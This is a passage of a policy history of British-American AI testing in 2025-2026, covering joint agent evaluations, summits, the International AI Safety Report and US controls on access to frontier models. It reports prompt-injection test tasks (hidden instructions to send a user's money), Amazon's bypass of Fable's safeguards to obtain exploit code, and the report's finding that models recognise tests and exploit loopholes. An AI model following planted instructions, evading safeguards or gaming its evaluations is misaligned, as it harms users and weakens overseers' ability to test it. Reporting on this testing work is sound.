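For the fraud and leakage tests, the institutes took most of their tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe the method in detail. There were 156 tasks in each of nine languages, from English to Telugu. Two models, whose names the institutes did not publish, acted as agents with simulated tools, so an agent that agreed to move stolen money moved none. The tasks were of three kinds:

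- harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport, which the agent should refuse
- harmless requests that involved reading a file or web page with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger, which the agent should ignore
- harmless requests with a trap, such as posting a batch of messages when one of them contains a password

People marked each record of the agent's actions as a pass or a fail. Two other language models marked the same records so that the institutes could test whether automated marking was good enough.

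The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%. In the network's earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the best results reached about 99%. The models and topics were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that safeguards built for chatbots protect people less well when a model can take actions.

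The pass rate depends on more than safety. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request, and on the tasks with a trap it also failed if it could not work the tools. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A low score could therefore mean that an agent was dangerous, clumsy or both. Some agents copied a hidden instruction as ordinary text without recognising it as a command, which presumably counted as a pass.

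The differences between languages are also less certain than they look, because each model attempted the tasks only once in each language. For a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.08

or about eight percentage points either way. The gap between the two models is much larger than that, but many of the gaps between languages are not. Errors in translating the tools added to the uncertainty.

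The results on automated marking were probably more useful. One marking model disagreed with the human markers on about 23% of the records and the other on about 28%, mostly because the models were too lenient. In one task the user asked the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts to a personal one. The human markers judged this malicious, but the marking models judged it harmless. An institute with a small staff will be tempted to let a model do its marking, and these results suggest that the model would miss some of the behaviour the institute was looking for.

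In the hacking tests, Britain, the European Union and Australia ran two open models on public challenges under different settings. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that raising the limit on the text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the virtual machines turned up in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. The models could still have solved those tasks in other ways, but the faults may have led the testers to underestimate the models' abilities.

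This was the largest exercise the network had run, and its members learned things about method faster than one institute would have alone. It was also much less sensitive than the British and American test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in 2024.

### A network without "safety" in its name

The American institute, by then called CAISI, hosted the network's next meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. Afterwards the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator of the network, which the United States had chaired when it began.

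The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's change of name to its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said Britain's aim as coordinator was to make trust "the foundation of progress". Neither he nor the institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, mentioned safety in his statement. The trade publication MLex stated the omission directly in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

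The network's new name refers only to a method, not to a purpose as the old one did. In effect, the members conceded that they no longer had to agree on why they were testing AI, as long as they agreed on how. This mainly benefited the Trump administration, which had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier. FedScoop reported that NIST also dropped the word when it reorganised and renamed its AI consortium in 2026, in line with the AI Action Plan. No published document shows that Washington asked for the network's new name. But CAISI had missed the July exercise and then hosted the meeting that confirmed the change, which is at least consistent with a bargain to keep the Americans involved.

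The change was a small concession for Britain, which had renamed its own institute that February, and a bigger one for Canada and Singapore, whose institutes still have "safety" in their names.

The two governments now described the network differently. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST wrote that CAISI had founded the network in November 2024, although the centre did not get that name until seven months later. NIST also wrote that the centre took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to advocate for American interests. British ministers presented the network as a way to build public trust and speed up the adoption of AI.

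### What the testers could agree on

In February 2026 the members published the points they had agreed on in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. For example, testers should decide what they are measuring before they start and publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. They should also check their results for faults, report how uncertain they are, and consider different languages and cultures. Many published AI evaluations do not meet these ordinary scientific standards.

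The members left open whether testers should work from a "risk model", an explanation of how the ability they are measuring could lead to real-world harm. Supporters thought this tied a test to a concrete danger. Others pointed out that many evaluations do not measure risk. The new name had let the members avoid a closely related question, whether the network exists to prevent harm. If it does, they would presumably want to know what harm each test is about.

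The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators, such as companies that test models for a client. It draws most heavily on NIST's draft guidance and points readers to AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot for ready-made tests.

Much of the advice is about comparing models fairly. Testers should always score answers by the same criteria, but need not always give every model the same prompt. If the aim is to measure the most each model can do, a prompt that suits one model and confuses another will give a misleading result. The guide also warns about tests that have become too easy to show differences between the best models, and about questions that have leaked into training data. It tells testers to check automated scores against human judgements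 on a representative sample, a step the July 2025 exercise had shown to be necessary.

The guide does not cover tests of safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks, or tests of a model's propensities (how likely it is to behave in a certain way). The British and American institutes had jointly tested both agents and safeguards in 2024. The guide starts with automated question-and-answer tests because new evaluators will probably run those first. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Still, the guide covers the part of testing that raises the fewest questions about national security or developers' secrets.

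The institutes continued to cooperate fairly well on testing methods despite their governments' disagreements. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to calculate a margin of error, and the Trump administration had its own reasons to want American methods adopted abroad. Cooperation on the models themselves was more fragile. The network has no power to obtain models for its members. The British and American institutes continued to test products from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, but outside the network, under voluntary arrangements with the companies.

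### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. Britain and the United States both signed its declaration, as MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) reported. The other G7 members and China also signed. Published counts of the signatories range from 88 to about 91 countries and organisations.

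India organised the declaration around seven themes, including training people, widening access to AI, making AI systems trustworthy and energy-efficient, using AI in science, and sharing the resources needed to build it, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The preamble, reproduced in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), calls for "further international cooperation" so that everyone shares in the benefits. The signatories described secure and trustworthy AI as "foundational to building trust", but made no concrete commitments and only noted some voluntary initiatives, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports.

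Brookings thought the American signature noteworthy after the refusal in Paris. The reason is more likely commercial than a difference in wording, since the Paris declaration also covered wider access and energy use. The head of the American delegation, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, had come to promote a programme for exporting American AI, and refusing to sign would have offended the host and many potential customers.

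Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is hard to reconcile with the reasons it gave for not signing in Paris. It had complained that the Paris text lacked "practical clarity on global governance", but the New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments and is unlikely to have been any clearer. Britain had now made the same choice as the United States at two summits in a row, which gives a little support to the view that it was following Washington in Paris. However, almost every major country signed in New Delhi, so Britain would have needed a strong reason to refuse.

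### The American case against global governance

Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that rules for AI must be local because they have to suit the needs of particular people. In his view, international bodies such as the UN's new dialogue on AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and policies built around speculative risks protected the leading companies and shut developing countries out of the market. He told governments to pursue "sovereignty" by buying the best technology, which he said was American, and building their own systems on top of it.

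The argument about leading companies repeats the one Vance made in Paris, and it has the same weakness when the rules apply only to the largest developers. The argument about sovereignty is also incomplete, because a country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American models may control the data centre but still depends on an American company, and on the American government, for the next version. Kratsios promised that buyers would own what they bought, but this does not cover a model that the American government does not let them have.

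He was open to some rules. He told the summit that people would trust AI only if governments protected the public's interests, and that the administration wanted Congress to pass a national framework covering children, censorship, intellectual property and workers. He also announced an industry-led initiative to develop standards for AI agents. He objected mainly to foreign and international bodies making the rules. The New Delhi declaration was easy to accept on those terms because it was non-binding and created no new body.

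Kratsios welcomed the summits' move from safety to "action" and then to "impact", though he suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic. The table suggests that the change was more substantial than he thought.

| Summit | Main subject | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Dangers of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety science and a network of institutes | Signed | Signed |
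| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, access and AI in the public interest | Refused | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development, access and economic growth | Signed | Signed |
| Geneva, June 2027 (planned) | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | – | – |

After the Paris summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that the series might no longer serve the purpose its founders planned at Bletchley. The New Delhi summit seems to have proved him right. Its broader agenda brought in many more governments, which have good reasons to care about access to AI, but left less room for the few that can test frontier models. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, the Geneva summit will be on 21 and 22 June 2027 and will cover both the economic opportunities of AI and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The Swiss describe it as a summit on AI "governance", a word Kratsios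 had objected to.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a regular scientific review of advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The British government published the first full edition in January 2025. Ali (2025) noted in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that contributors came from 33 countries and intergovernmental bodies. The US Department of Commerce was among the report's backers.

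The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out without American backing just before the New Delhi summit. It lists more than 30 governments and organisations that nominated expert advisers, including Britain, China, France and India but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts and then declined to support the final version. The Commerce Department gave no public explanation.

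The British government was more closely involved than any other. AISI staff ran the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the government owns the copyright. Narayan wrote one of the forewords, in which he promised continued support for international partnerships and for AISI.

The report's content does not obviously explain the American withdrawal. Bengio's team had narrowed the report to risks at the frontier of AI. It dropped bias and environmental effects, two subjects the Trump administration disliked, along with privacy and copyright. The report also made no policy recommendations. The administration may still have objected to a report devoted to risk, including loss of control, or it may have been avoiding international projects.

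The withdrawal did little damage to the science, since researchers at Stanford, MIT and Berkeley worked on the report, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were among its reviewers. The damage was political, because governments find it harder to dismiss findings they have endorsed. One finding directly concerns the institutes. Bengio and colleagues concluded that testing before release had become less reliable, because models had become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. They also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon.

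### The UN's panel and dialogue

The two governments differed most clearly at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments on AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records the European Union's delegate welcoming the consensus on the resolution, so the United States had not forced a vote at that stage.

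Six months later, the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

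The objection does not fit the panel very well, because the panel summarises research and cannot regulate anyone. It applies better to a future UN body with real powers, which the administration may have feared would follow.

Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, presumably including Britain. The British delegate supported the panel but wanted it to earn trust, and urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and settling disagreements. This practical request was much closer to the British position at Bletchley than anything in the declarations from Paris or New Delhi.

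The White House sent an adviser, Katie Strickland, to the dialogue's first meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) described this as participation "at the working level". The panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report estimating that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An agreement on frontier AI without the United States would therefore leave out most of that computing power.

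The dialogue may not last long. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's members have three-year terms. In comments sent in beforehand, governments put help with building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

The Trump administration did make international agreements on AI when it chose the subject and the partners. By June 2026 it had persuaded 24 countries and other partners to join Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals, and 34 countries had signed an American statement in favour of AI-led growth. Meanwhile, China was gathering support for a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which 29 countries had agreed to establish by July. The British and American governments could also still agree on narrow questions. In June they and the other G7 leaders backed coordinated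 measures against AI-generated images of child abuse.

### Britain's partnership with Canada

Britain also built partnerships with individual countries. It announced one with Canada on the science of AI safety in May 2024, a month after its memorandum with the United States, and the two governments renewed it on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out what they plan to share:

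- work on compatible security standards for AI, and a list of priorities for common international ones
- information about AI security, including sensitive reports sent through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States
- lessons on making society more resilient to AI
- regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, what new risks they bring and how to test them

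They are also "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which is cautious language for a partnership more than two years old. In April 2024 Britain and the United States had already said they intended to carry out at least one joint test.

The agreement should still be useful to AISI. Canada has strong AI researchers, and its institute has worked on one of the harder practical questions, how much testers should publish. In a paper for the network, it argued that they should publish as much as possible, except details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. The two countries can share the cost of developing tests and compare results on any publicly available model, including Chinese models with public weights. They also seem to agree politically. At the UN in September, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had signed a call for control of frontier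 AI models, and Andy Burnham had promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

The announcement does not mention access to developers' unreleased models, and Canada could not provide it. The companies that make the leading Western models are American, and the Canadian institute depends on their goodwill as much as AISI does. If a developer showed a new model to the Canadian institute but not to AISI, its contract could bar the Canadian institute from sharing its findings. If the developer showed the model to neither, both could test it only after release, when criminals could use it too. The channel for sensitive information also belongs to an alliance that includes the United States.

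An institute also learns less from testing the public version of a model than from testing versions with some protections removed, which OpenAI had given AISI. Britain and Canada can pool staff and methods, but they cannot make such versions themselves when a company keeps the weights secret.

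## American control over who gets new models, April to August 2026

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration, which had spent a year arguing against AI regulation, began to decide who could use the most capable American models. In April it objected to Anthropic's plan to give a new model to more companies. In June it barred foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit a release to customers the government had approved. Officials treated these actions as cybersecurity policy. Only the ban on foreign nationals was backed by a legal order. Britain and other governments that relied on developers to grant access voluntarily now also needed the US government not to object.

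### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

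This skill helps defenders repair software and attackers break into it, so it matters who gets the model first. Anthropic gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It hoped they would fix the worst flaws before other developers had similar models. Anthropic chose the recipients itself at this stage, though it was already discussing the model with American officials.

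### AISI's evaluation of the model

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing Claude Mythos Preview as uniquely powerful. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which also had access to the model, independently tested it and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI first used capture-the-flag challenges, as in the joint tests of 2024. On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

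Such challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. It estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

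Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial equipment.

AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack and lacked common defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. However, its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker with a larger budget could probably achieve more with it.

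Ten attempts are also too few to measure the success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six successes on "The Last Ones" could be chance. The success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that network before.

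These evaluations show how voluntary access helped Britain and others. Anthropic had announced a danger that outsiders could not measure. AISI published figures, a method and reasons for caution, which other governments and companies could use to decide how quickly to strengthen their defences.

### From a customer list to an executive order

White House officials, who also wanted wider government access to Mythos, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Relations were already poor because the Pentagon had tried earlier in the year to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was challenging the decision in court.

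At the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House's reasons were security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The administration apparently cited no law, and it had no obvious power to overrule a private company's choice of customers.

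Officials then tried to set up a regular procedure. On 5 May CAISI announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to models before release, according to EY. Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Trump had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a revised version on 2 June.

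*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. In it, Trump told the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, to use classified tests to help decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". He also gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other "trusted partners". Developers could also work with the government to choose those partners.

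Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. Officials could therefore help choose a model's first users but could not insist on their choice. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* pointed out that this could let the administration influence which companies joined schemes such as Anthropic's.

### The ban on foreign nationals

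On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted security partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

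The government had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Sacks said the method allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and already known.

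Anthropic later tested the claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the ban kept very little from an attacker. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government published no evidence to the contrary.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied the ban to people from every country. The department also cited a power to impose interim controls on new technology essential to national security.

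It was less clear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but never see the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

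The Commerce Department could reply that foreigners can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested a different argument, that some answers might be controlled information because they help people build tools for cyberattacks. But the department had restricted whole models, not particular answers. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it. The department's legal case was probably strong only where foreign employees handled the weights themselves.

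On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

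### GPT-5.6 and the approval of customers

Two White House offices, one for science and technology policy and the other headed by the national cyber director (ONCD), wanted OpenAI to restrict the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and asked the company to do so. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

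OpenAI received a request, not a legal order, and the framework Trump had called for in his June order did not yet exist. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was complying because this was the quickest way to a wider release, which followed on 9 July. The government had just shut down the best models of OpenAI's main competitor, which by Sacks's account had refused a request, so OpenAI's executives did not need a formal threat to see the risk of refusing.

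On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. ChinaTechNews republished the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The official said testing and meetings with government experts were voluntary.

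The official's statement matches the text of the June order but not what had happened since. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had listed permitted users of Mythos 5 by name. On 30 June he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A company could legally have refused ONCD's request, but after 12 June it could not be sure that refusing would have no consequences. The administration later sought further promises through the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September.

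### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The same June order set up a clearinghouse to handle the many software flaws that models like Mythos were finding. If several companies scan the same program, they waste effort and may overwhelm the volunteers who maintain it with duplicate reports. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the scanning, confirm that the flaws were real and decide which to fix first. The White House (2026) announced in mid-July that the clearinghouse was already working under the name Gold Eagle, using existing legal powers.

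One of CNBC's sources said Gold Eagle would also have the White House approve which companies got new models. That would greatly expand its official job, because Trump's order gave the clearinghouse only work on flaws and repairs, and put the joint selection of trusted partners in a separate section on voluntary cooperation. According to SecurityWeek, the White House did not disclose which companies took part or how officials ranked the flaws, so outsiders could not easily tell how far the clearinghouse's role extended.

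### The agencies in charge

| Body | Part in the controls | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ONCD | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6; advises on which models count as covered | Request; June order |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Joined the request to OpenAI; advises on covered models | Request; June order |
| Commerce Department | Imposed and lifted the ban on foreign nationals | Export control law, in a disputed reading |
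| CAISI | Tested models before release and checked Fable's safeguards | Voluntary agreements |
| NSA | Runs classified tests and decides which models are covered | June order |
| Treasury | Houses Gold Eagle and helps design the voluntary framework | June order |
| CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency | Supports Gold Eagle and helps design the framework | June order |

CAISI, AISI's American partner, did useful work but had little authority. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. In October 2024 Biden had placed the American institute at the centre of the government's testing system, but Trump did not mention CAISI in the June order and gave its parent agency, NIST, only an advisory part in the framework. By the summer of 2026 CAISI could share methods and findings with AISI, but it did not decide who got a model.

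### Security screening and safety regulation

The Trump administration opposed AI regulation, but it could accept these controls because they were meant to keep a useful capability from enemies while the United States went on using it. Three days after his June order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. Safety regulation, by contrast, is meant to protect the public from a product, including from accidents its maker did not foresee. The screening also covered a narrower set of dangers. Only hacking ability could make a model "covered", so one that deceived its operators or helped design a pathogen would not qualify on those grounds.

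The procedure also differed from that of a safety regulator, which normally publishes its rules in advance, applies them to every company above a certain size and lets companies appeal. Officials in 2026 used private letters and telephone calls. They restricted Anthropic's models and then OpenAI's on different terms, and the June order gave companies no rights they could enforce in court. Officials could therefore act within days of Amazon's report, which an ordinary regulator could hardly have done, but developers could not know beforehand what would get a model withdrawn.

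Screening is also much less open. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, and AISI published its results on Mythos Preview, but the NSA's tests and thresholds are classified. This secrecy is sensible, because a published test would show attackers what to aim for, but it also means that outsiders can't tell whether the government restricted a model because it was dangerous or because its maker was out of favour. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave people more reason to suspect favouritism when he celebrated the June ban as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

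The voluntary framework had weaknesses even as a security measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a major developer might decline to take part, that the NSA might define covered models too narrowly and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It added that collecting details of powerful models in government systems would create a target for spies.

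### The case for the controls

The main argument for controlling access is that it gives defenders time. If a new model can find flaws faster than people can repair them, a delay of a few months lets defenders repair the most important ones first. Anthropic accepted this reasoning when it held back Mythos Preview. Supporters of government control would add that a company loses money by restricting its customers, and that it knows less than the NSA about what foreign intelligence services are trying to obtain. Concern about Chinese access helped prompt the June ban, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026).

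The further behind competitors are, the more time a restriction gains. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind the frontier (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Half a year is long enough to fix many flaws if an organisation like Gold Eagle works well. But on 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which CNBC described as largely matching Fable and GPT-5.6. This does not prove that the restrictions had become pointless, because a model can match others in general performance without matching their hacking ability. The announcement alarmed Sacks, who had defended the ban in June and now warned that America would lose the AI race "if we bog ourselves down".

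There is a good case for a short delay and for giving defenders priority, but a much weaker one for a ban based on nationality. Under the June order, a security team at a British hospital could not use Fable to repair its systems, yet the order did not cover American criminals.

### Objections from companies, allies and defenders of free expression

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order was none of those things. It also argued that nobody can yet build safeguards without any gaps, so withdrawing models over a narrow gap would stop almost every new release. This is a strong objection to the standard Commerce seemed to be using, though it would not apply to a method that defeated all of a model's safeguards at once. OpenAI said government selection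 of customers should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech took the civil liberties objection to court by suing the government. The company argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions to preserve the free flow of ideas. That protection is in a different statute from the one Commerce used, but the export rules have their own exception for widely distributed software, based on similar free speech values. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the more practical complaint that export controls work only where there are physical goods to track.

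Other critics thought the administration had done too little. According to California Insider, Senator Bernie Sanders said Trump's June order did "almost nothing to protect Americans" because it was voluntary. Sanders and Anthropic both wanted Congress to act, but for nearly opposite reasons.

Allied governments had the least influence. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the June order asking the White House to exempt Britain, and that Washington replied there was "zero chance". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the administration's approach as volatile and damaging to global safety. The volatility arguably harmed allies as much as the ban did, because a bank or hospital cannot plan its defences around a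 model that may be withdrawn overnight and restored 19 days later.

### The consequences for British access

Britain's voluntary arrangements had worked well until June. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable before release. AISI had also spent part of the weeks before Fable's launch looking for ways around the model's safeguards. On the terms Anthropic described, the ban still covered British officials in the same way as anyone else without American nationality or residence, with no exception for a government that had helped make the model safer.

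It was also discouraging that American organisations regained access first. Selected ones got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, while at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners. Anthropic made its new promises of early testing to the American government. A developer that needed permission from officials in Washington to sell its models now had a reason to ask them before showing one to a foreign institute, even if no rule required it.

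Britain could do little about this alone, because it still had no law requiring companies to submit models. Ministers pointed to their investments in British AI companies and hardware, but these could not soon produce a substitute for the leading American models.

The United States and Britain continued to cooperate on work that did not involve unreleased models. On 15 July their cybersecurity agencies, with Dutch and Japanese partners, issued joint guidance on handling software flaws, according to Inside Privacy. But AISI did not get Anthropic's next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, before its launch on 1 September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ONCD's request that developers hold models back from British testers became public that autumn.

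## The American request to withhold models from British testers, September and October 2026

Anthropic released its most capable model on 1 September 2026 without letting the AI Security Institute (AISI) test it first. Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had examined them. The request had no legal force, but at least Anthropic seems to have followed it. The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, and AISI tested Anthropic's next major model before its release.

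### The release of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, which blocks many requests about hacking and biology. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted users, at first all American organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

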